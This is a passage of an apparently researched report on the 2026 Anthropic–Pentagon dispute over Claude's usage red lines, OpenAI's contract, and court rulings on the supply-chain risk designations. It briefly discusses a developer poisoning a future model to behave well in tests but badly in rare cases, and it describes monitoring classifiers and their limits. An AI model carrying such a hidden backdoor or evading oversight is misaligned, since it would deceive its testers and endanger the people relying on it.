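Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The DPA expressly allows compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled First Amendment question about whether a developer expresses its values in how it trains a model.

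A reluctant developer might also do the retraining slowly or badly, and the Pentagon would find it difficult to tell deliberate obstruction from an ordinary training failure. Officials might prefer to retrain the model themselves, which can be cheap, as the Llama 2 example showed, but they would need the weights and the right to modify them. A developer that sells only the use of its model could say that it does not supply these either.

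Of the three demands, the first is therefore the easiest to defend in court and the last is the hardest. Because of the criminal penalties, a developer that received any of these orders would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. But officials may never need to issue an order. Baker observes that the possibility of using the DPA can be enough to get a company to cooperate.

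In February, Anthropic kept its two limits despite the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Pentagon did not carry out the threat, but it declared the company a supply-chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later counted the threat against the government, because officials could not easily explain why a company they had wanted to treat as essential to national security was a danger a week later.

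## Developers' usage limits and the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

The two limits that Anthropic refused to drop were in its usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with its models. A use that a developer refuses to permit for any customer is often called a red line. A usage policy is one way a developer can limit use, and it works only if the customer cooperates.

### Three layers of limits

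A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests. It can also run monitoring systems alongside the model, such as the classifiers on Fable 5, and write a usage policy into its customer contracts.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in August that the commercial version of Claude has all three layers of protection, but the military's version is much less protected. Anthropic tailors the military's version, Claude Gov, to national security work, so it refuses fewer requests. Its monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Its usage policy is also looser, though it keeps the two red lines against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

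Anthropic had only the contract to protect its red lines on military systems, and it could not see or stop a violation. The limits could still affect what the military did, because its lawyers and contractors would have to consider whether the policy allowed a planned use. If the limits had no effect, the Pentagon would have had little reason to fight over them.

Developers can also change their own usage limits. More than 3,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google kept working on the contract but did not seek a follow-on, and said it would not develop AI for weapons, according to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Google dropped its ban on such work in 2025, and OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses a year earlier, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants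 Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

### The negotiation up to 27 February

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies would build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to what the contracts called "warfighting". Defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Both red lines were in force during this time, and the Pentagon did not treat them as a security risk.

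The conflict began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two red lines. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email.

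On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". After this, Michael could not easily accept Anthropic's red lines without making an exception to the secretary's order.

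The argument also became public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, including by democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

They met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

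The two threats were hard to reconcile. A customer can reasonably fear depending on a supplier, but that would be a reason to find a second supplier, and it does not obviously make the first one a saboteur.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon had requested. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

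At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and the wider ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

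The California court struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion in a separate case under a different statute, Reuters reported on 25 September (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's central argument is that a supplier that can forbid what the law allows has some control over national defence without answering to the public. Voters can remove a president who misuses military power, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

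Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to make decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". But she objected to companies' influence over targeting as well as to their guardrails, so she was not endorsing an unrestricted model.

The limits are also hard to define in practice. A ship's defences may have to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can approve each shot, and lawyers could disagree about whether that is lethal autonomous warfare. They could also disagree about how many Americans an intelligence search must cover before it becomes mass surveillance. A commander can't wait for a supplier to settle such questions. If every supplier had its own list of prohibited uses, officers would need to remember which models they could use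 for each task.

Michael claimed that Anthropic wanted this sort of control. In a March memorandum justifying the designation, he wrote that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines.

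The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. It described the arrangement in Michael's account as an offer to permit exceptions. That description is fair, since a ban with exceptions restricts the military less than a ban without them. But an officer who had to phone a company during an attack would still need its permission to act, so Michael's worry makes sense even on the court's reading. That worry is a good reason to reject this proposal, but a weaker reason to reject limits that the two sides could define in advance.

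Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. He did not identify any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two red lines. It argued that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Language models sometimes make mistaken judgments or act against their developers' intentions, and the risk is greater when nobody supervises them. A mistake by an autonomous weapon could kill civilians or the military's own troops.

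In an email on 15 January, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not trying to second-guess military expertise. On this view, the company is like an aircraft maker that sets a maximum load.

The Pentagon could reply that it tests each new Claude model before using it and can judge whether the model is good enough. The military knows more than Anthropic about weapons and the conditions in which it uses them, although Anthropic knows more about how it trained Claude. Anthropic's objection should no longer apply if models become reliable enough, so the company would eventually have to explain what evidence of reliability it would accept.

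The surveillance argument doesn't depend on Claude making mistakes, and a more capable model may make the problem worse. US agencies can buy some personal data, such as location records, from commercial brokers without a warrant. They would once have needed huge numbers of analysts to combine such records into a detailed picture of millions of lives, but a model could do much of this work cheaply. Anthropic told the Pentagon that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

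One reply is that Congress should update the law if it is out of date. This is a strong argument against letting a company decide what the government may do, but a less persuasive reason to require the company to provide the tool in the meantime.

Much of the disagreement is about whether Anthropic was restricting the government or only its own product. Hegseth's remark that he had many other vendors supports the second description, because the Pentagon could do the same lawful things with another company's model. But switching takes time, which gave Anthropic some leverage. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work, about seven months after Trump's order.

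### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified military networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published some of the agreement's language the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and on 2 March it announced stronger wording on surveillance. Between these two announcements, according to The Decoder, users rallied behind Anthropic and made Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store.

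OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions, such as scoring citizens' behaviour. It also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. Whether it did depends on whether one looks at the contract or the technology.

| | Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses that the policy does not prohibit | "All lawful purposes" |
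| Autonomous weapons | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Bars the model from independently directing weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | Prohibits mass surveillance of Americans | Bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data |
| Technical control | Anthropic can't monitor or block uses | OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards in the cloud |

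Anthropic's limit on weapons applies even when the law permits the use, whereas OpenAI's applies only when a law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI's agreement cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive allows such weapons but requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the military considerable discretion. The contract therefore let the government decide where OpenAI's limit lay, which probably explains why the Pentagon could accept the wording.

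OpenAI's surveillance terms are stronger because they appear to prohibit some activities that the law would otherwise allow. The March amendment covers the "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans with commercially acquired data, which agencies can sometimes buy legally. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

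Former officials interviewed by The Intercept (2026) were sceptical. One, speaking anonymously, called the wording about intentional surveillance a "get out of jail free card". Agencies often collect Americans' information incidentally while pursuing foreign targets, and the amendment may not cover this. It also does not clearly cover Anthropic's example of a model that gathers more than its user intended. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies.

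OpenAI's position on technical control looks much better than Anthropic's. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers and independently check that the Pentagon respects the red lines, with its own security-cleared staff helping to oversee the work. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the cloud-only agreement does not allow. The cloud restriction is an obstacle for a drone that loses its connection, but it does not alone rule out every autonomous attack, because a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network.

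Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Outsiders can't easily judge whether he is right. The Intercept obtained a 27 February version of OpenAI's agreement through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, but the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document produced in the same lawsuit that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a Pentagon proposal it had rejected. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon said the phrase was in no active contract with OpenAI. The corresponding passage in the February version is also blacked out. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the Pentagon asked for changes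 to the model's behavior as well as to the contract.

### Whether "lawful" adds a limit

An "all lawful uses" term adds no new restriction on what the military may do, because the government has to obey the law whether or not a contract mentions it. The term might give the developer a remedy, because an illegal use would also be a breach of contract. But the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide first whether a use was lawful, and a developer that can't see a classified operation has little chance of challenging their decision.

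OpenAI says later changes in law or policy can't loosen its limits, because its contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing. The published wording only partly supports this. The passage on testing autonomous systems cites Directive 3000.09 by date, but the sentence on human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", which the Pentagon could argue means whatever policy is in force at the time. Unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer.

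OpenAI says that, "as with any contract", it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. But Trope explains that the standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires a contractor to keep working until the two sides or a court resolve the dispute. A company that stops early may itself be in breach and may harm its chances of winning later contracts. This clause may not apply to OpenAI, because the Pentagon can sign prototype agreements outside the standard procurement rules. Even so, a developer may be unable to cut off the military's access as soon as it suspects a violation. OpenAI's control over its cloud safeguards may be more useful in practice than its right to terminate.

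### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

By 1 May the Pentagon had signed agreements for classified use with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026). Given Hegseth's January order, Google and xAI probably accepted the "all lawful uses" term, but as of early December 2026 neither is known to have published its classified contract.

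The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI documents it received. This is weak evidence that the companies have no oversight safeguards, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for the contracts covering their classified work. So it is unclear whether either company can monitor military use or block a prohibited request.

Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *A Tale of Three Contracts* called the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use" highly unusual. The demand may be less unusual now that the department has made it standard policy. A developer that wants stricter terms has less bargaining power when its main competitors have already signed, although it can still decline the work.

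### Contract rules at other agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, considered a similar demand for civilian contracts. In March it proposed a clause giving the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). The clause would also have barred systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", but it would not have required the developer to retrain the model.

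This would have been awkward for companies that build products on another company's model. Another law firm, Baker Botts, gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with the government's terms, while using that provider's model under a standard agreement it could not negotiate.

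In its June revision, GSA retreated from the broad licence, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported. The final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets the agency use new contract terms before it completes formal rulemaking. The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature, but generally not when a contractor uses AI only internally.

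Neither *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) nor *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) lists a licence for all lawful uses among the final terms of the GSA's AI contract clause. The clause overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it, and a developer's red line would conflict with such a licence. Without the licence, a civilian agency can probably still buy a model that comes with a red line.

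The clause allows the government to suspend its use of a model at any time and to test the model for bias, truthfulness and safety. A contractor must also notify the government within seven days of a material change that significantly weakens the model's safety guardrails. Civilian agencies will thus be warned of such changes, while the Pentagon has been asking developers for fewer restrictions.

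## Exclusion under the Pentagon's own procurement statute, and the California ruling

When Anthropic kept its two red lines, the Pentagon could have simply bought from another supplier, but it declared the company a supply-chain risk under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. As of September, no other American company had received this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case: Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 in a 59-page ruling.

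### What section 3252 allows

Congress passed the provision in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. A supplier might, for instance, slip malicious code into a component. In its 2012 instructions for applying the law, the Pentagon described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

The provision appears in the U.S. Code as *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a covered system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it or degrade it, but does not define "adversary". A covered system is a national security system, such as one the military uses for intelligence work, for commanding troops or as an integral part of a weapon.

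To reduce supply-chain risk, the secretary of defence can reject a bidder or tell a contractor not to use a particular subcontractor. The power applies only to purchases whose terms already address that risk. A standard provision, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), tells bidders about the power, repeats the statute's definition of the risk, and warns that the government may consider non-public information.

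Before acting, the secretary must consult officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The notice must summarise the risk assessment and explain which milder measures the secretary considered and why they would not work.

The secretary can also keep the reasons for an exclusion secret if disclosing them would be more dangerous than withholding them. The statute then bars bid protests and, on a broad reading, any review in federal court. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon filed its entire record on the court's public docket. A future secretary who relied on secrecy might be much harder to challenge.

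Section 3252 gives the secretary no power over other agencies' purchases, or over military contractors' unrelated business with the excluded company, so its reach is narrower than many contractors feared in March. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) reports that government lawyers conceded contractors could still use Claude for commercial customers and other agencies. A contractor with a general licence could even use Claude to write software for a national security system, because Anthropic would not be its formal subcontractor. Excluding Claude from sensitive military systems while allowing contractors to write code for those systems with it would have been inconsistent with a fear of sabotage.

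### The March designation

Hegseth announced the designation on social media on Friday 27 February, and his officials wrote the analysis afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, produced a four-page memorandum. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March. The exclusion took effect immediately and was permanent, though the company had 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon.

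The memorandum contains the government's entire rationale. Michael wrote that a manageable business negotiation had become an "unacceptable national security threat". He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law and sought what he called an approval role in operations. It rose further, he said, because the company was using the talks for publicity and acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and because its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. Michael concluded that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk.

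He also argued on technical grounds that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed a red line. The military would then be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

The government dropped this argument during the lawsuit because Anthropic cannot access a model that the military has installed. On 17 March, Michael still told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

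The officials' remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly poison a future model. This is harder to dismiss, because a developer could train a model to behave well in tests and badly in some rare situation. But each new version is tested with prompts that imitate real tasks, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government gave no evidence that the tests were inadequate. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only the claim that officials could not trust Anthropic.

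### Retaliation for speech

Both sides asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when nobody genuinely disputes the facts that matter.

Anthropic claimed that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could then win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

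Government lawyers replied that the case was a contract dispute and involved no speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had argued publicly about the proper limits on the government's use of AI. She cited a 2018 Supreme Court decision on public-sector unions, which held that contract bargaining can raise matters of great public concern. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others from speaking.

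Lin relied largely on officials' own words to establish the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael's memorandum had listed the company's public statements among the reasons the risk had grown. The memorandum is probably the most damaging evidence, because it was the formal justification for the designation rather than a social media post.

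The government's best reply was that Anthropic's refusal of its contract terms, rather than its public speech, led to the designation. Anthropic had spoken about AI safety for years without being punished, and officials acted only after the refusal. Hegseth had also threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei refused publicly. It's quite plausible that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had refused privately.

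Lin answered that Hegseth made the threat only after the press had covered the dispute, and that nobody had expressed distrust of Anthropic in the private talks. She also cited a filing in which the government said the company might tamper with its model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms. That inference looks weak, since Hegseth had offered the company that option. But the government had the burden of proving that a contract dispute alone would have led it to impose a ban across all agencies and military contractors.

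The government also asked for *Pickering* balancing, a more lenient test that courts use when officials act as an employer or a customer. Under it, a judge weighs the speaker's rights against the government's practical needs. Lin held that the test did not apply, because an ordinary customer does not forbid other companies to deal with a supplier. She added that the government would have lost even under this test, because the measures covered agencies with no role in national security and so went far beyond what was needed to guard against a poisoned military model.

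Officials' behaviour also made the fear of sabotage hard to believe. Michael had just described Anthropic as a threat to soldiers' lives, yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. The government argued that the continued negotiations proved it was not retaliating for speech. Lin thought they showed that officials were willing to make a quiet deal after a public punishment.

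The government may do better on this issue on appeal. Earlier in 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected a retaliation claim against an executive order even though hostile remarks about the people affected had accompanied the order. The court found a legitimate security reason for the order and concluded the president would have issued it anyway. Lin distinguished that case because the hostile language here was in the challenged measures themselves.

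### Notice and a chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away a protected interest. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, damage to a company's reputation counts as such a loss only if the company also loses something to which it has a legal right. Lin's ruling found both harms, because the government had officially labelled Anthropic an adversary and the company had lost its right to compete for federal work like anyone else.

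Government lawyers cited news reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring as evidence that it had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Before the injunction, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government did not rebut this estimate.

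The government also argued that Anthropic could challenge the designation afterwards, within the Pentagon and in court. Judges accept this in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it. Lin found no such urgency. Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. It's difficult to see why the military could safely keep using Claude until August if it was too dangerous for the Pentagon to spend a few weeks hearing Anthropic's side. Anthropic stressed this contradiction in its parallel case in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

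A recent appeals court decision helped Anthropic. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no principled reason to give a company less protection under section 3252.

Finally, the government argued that section 3252 itself allows the Pentagon to limit what it discloses. Lin accepted that designations without advance notice will often be constitutional, because many targets will be foreign actors with no due process rights. But a statute cannot remove an American company's constitutional rights. Advance notice would also have let Anthropic explain that it could not access the Pentagon's installed models, before Michael based a memorandum on the idea that it could.

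### Whether Anthropic fits the definition

The remaining claims mostly concerned the Administrative Procedure Act.

Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was the easiest issue to resolve. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. They asked Lin not to take his post literally because, they argued, he could not have meant to exceed his powers. She held that the post, which Hegseth had never withdrawn, was a final order in unqualified terms, and that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to hire contractors who disobeyed.

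The designation itself was a closer question. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's hostile statements, and its questions about how the military used Claude, raised the risk that the company would turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. The Pentagon also said the court should defer to its special expertise in predicting such risks.

Lin replied that Congress was concerned with covert attacks, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had not explained how months of polite but stubborn bargaining pointed to sabotage. If distrust were enough, the secretary could exclude any supplier that asked awkward questions, and the requirement that an exclusion be "necessary" would mean nothing. She concluded that the designation failed even with maximum deference.

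Lin's reading fits the text better than the Pentagon's does. The statute refers to sabotage and malice, and a supplier that announces its limits before signing a contract isn't hiding them. But the Pentagon's reading has some basis. "Otherwise subvert" is a broad phrase, the definition doesn't limit adversaries to foreigners, and a company that strongly opposed a military operation might conceivably interfere with a later model. Lin left open whether an American company could qualify as an adversary, but she required a concrete reason to suspect it of covert sabotage, and the Pentagon had none.

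### Missed steps and changing reasons

The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors but called them harmless.

Hegseth had written that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The court found no sign that officials had considered any, and his six identical notices to congressional committees did not discuss them. An obvious alternative was to stop using Claude under ordinary procurement powers, and Anthropic had offered to help with this. The government told the court that this would not have dealt with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. But Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules also provide ways to exclude risky subcontractors.

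The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. Pentagon regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, and he was negotiating with the company he was assessing at the time. He said reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for AI supply-chain assessments. Lin held that the Pentagon still had to follow its own regulations.

The Pentagon could fix this problem fairly easily. Editorial notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress removed the requirement for an intelligence assessment from the statute in December 2024. It survived only in the regulations, which the department can amend. The duty to consider milder measures is still in the statute, so the Pentagon can't remove it by amending the regulations.

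The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was firmly committed to the designation. Lin answered that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the decision, and that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. If a secretary could excuse skipped steps by showing that he had already decided, he would have little reason to follow them.

Lin also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, partly because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. All the government's supporting records dated from after Hegseth's announcement except a supplier report, which was prepared two days after his ultimatum and contained no evidence of the alleged risks. Government lawyers cited a 2022 Supreme Court case to argue that an official may start with a preferred outcome, but the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider its decision,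 while Michael's memorandum was ready after one business day. The government also changed its account of the danger during the lawsuit.

### The president's order to other agencies

Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and many complied within hours. Lin ruled that the law did not authorise the orders issued by the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The government had called the orders "internal IT housekeeping" and said each agency was choosing among optional AI models. Lin disagreed because the agencies had said they were carrying out Trump's order, and they had cut Anthropic off from future business. Five other agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, won on this claim because the record showed they had taken only interim steps.

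Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had no authority to issue such an order. The company had cited a few procurement statutes in passing, and Lin held that this did not prove a constitutional violation. Under Supreme Court precedent, a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the separation of powers.

The case is of limited use to other developers. Lin ruled against the agencies because they had carried out a retaliatory order without giving Anthropic notice. She did not hold that a president with a legitimate reason can never tell agencies to stop buying from a company.

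### The relief and the appeals

The court declared the measures unlawful, cancelled the designation and the contractor ban, and permanently barred the agencies from enforcing them. The government had asked Lin to return the designation to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in force, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's listing. She refused because the appeals court had found only procedural mistakes in that case, while in Anthropic's case the Pentagon had also misapplied section 3252. The government had not shown that the preliminary injunction had caused any harm in more than five months.

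The government had appealed against the preliminary injunction on 2 April, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026), but did not ask for an emergency stay. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported that Michael called the injunction ruling "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors. The Ninth Circuit then paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled on Anthropic's challenge to a second designation, made under a different statute. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September, so Anthropic remained excluded despite its victory in California.

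The Ninth Circuit appeal against the preliminary injunction was still open in October. Such an appeal usually becomes moot once a permanent injunction replaces the preliminary one, so the government would need to appeal separately against the August judgment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no such appeal in its summary of 19 October, a week before the usual 60-day deadline. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the Ninth Circuit will review the August judgment.

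### What the Pentagon may still do

MeriTalk reported that the judgment does not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to another provider. The department can lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy models from companies that accept its terms. According to Wiley, government lawyers said the Pentagon could also tell contractors not to use Claude when writing military software, but would have to do so separately from the section 3252 designation.

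The First Amendment still limits ordinary purchasing decisions. At the July hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no, and Lin wrote that under settled precedent it could not. But a supplier would struggle to prove such a motive if officials simply chose a competitor and gave a business reason.

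On 27 February, Hegseth had a business reason to stop using Claude. He wanted models for all lawful uses, and Anthropic would not supply them on those terms, but other companies would. Lin wrote in March that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". If Hegseth had done only that, Anthropic would have had little to sue over.

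## Exclusion under the federal supply-chain act, and the D.C. Circuit ruling

Judge Lin could cancel only one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth also invoked section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress assigned challenges under that section to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and no decision is known as of early December 2026.

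### How section 4713 works

Only the Pentagon can use section 3252, but the head of any executive agency can use section 4713. Section 4713 also covers information technology generally, not just national security systems. An agency can refuse to contract with a particular supplier and can bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), but an exclusion by the Pentagon does not bind the Treasury.

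The agency must normally notify the supplier first and give it 30 days to respond. The agency head must then find in writing, much as under section 3252, that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

If "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency head may "temporarily delay" the notice and act first. The agency must still give notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency. Hegseth used this shortened procedure.

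A supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court can review the exclusion. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the two designations separately, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

### The two definitions

Both statutes are about "supply chain risk", but they define it differently.

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
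| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| At what stage | From design to maintenance | From design to "disposition, or retirement" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
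| What is at risk | A national security system | Information technology, and the information on it |

"Any person" plainly includes a friendly American supplier, whereas "an adversary" suggests someone hostile. "Manipulate" is also broader than "subvert", because people manipulate systems for all sorts of reasons, while subverting one is hard to do with good intentions.

Section 4713 replaced the word "adversary" in the older section 3252 with "any person". Judges usually assume that Congress means something when it changes its wording, which is a good argument that a supplier need not be an adversary to fall under section 4713. The supplier's conduct may still have to be hostile, because Congress kept "sabotage" and "maliciously". Congress may have written "any person" to cover criminals and rogue employees as well as foreign states.

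### The refusal of a stay

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the exclusion during the case, presenting evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. On 8 April, 13 days after Lin had blocked the other designation, the court refused but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

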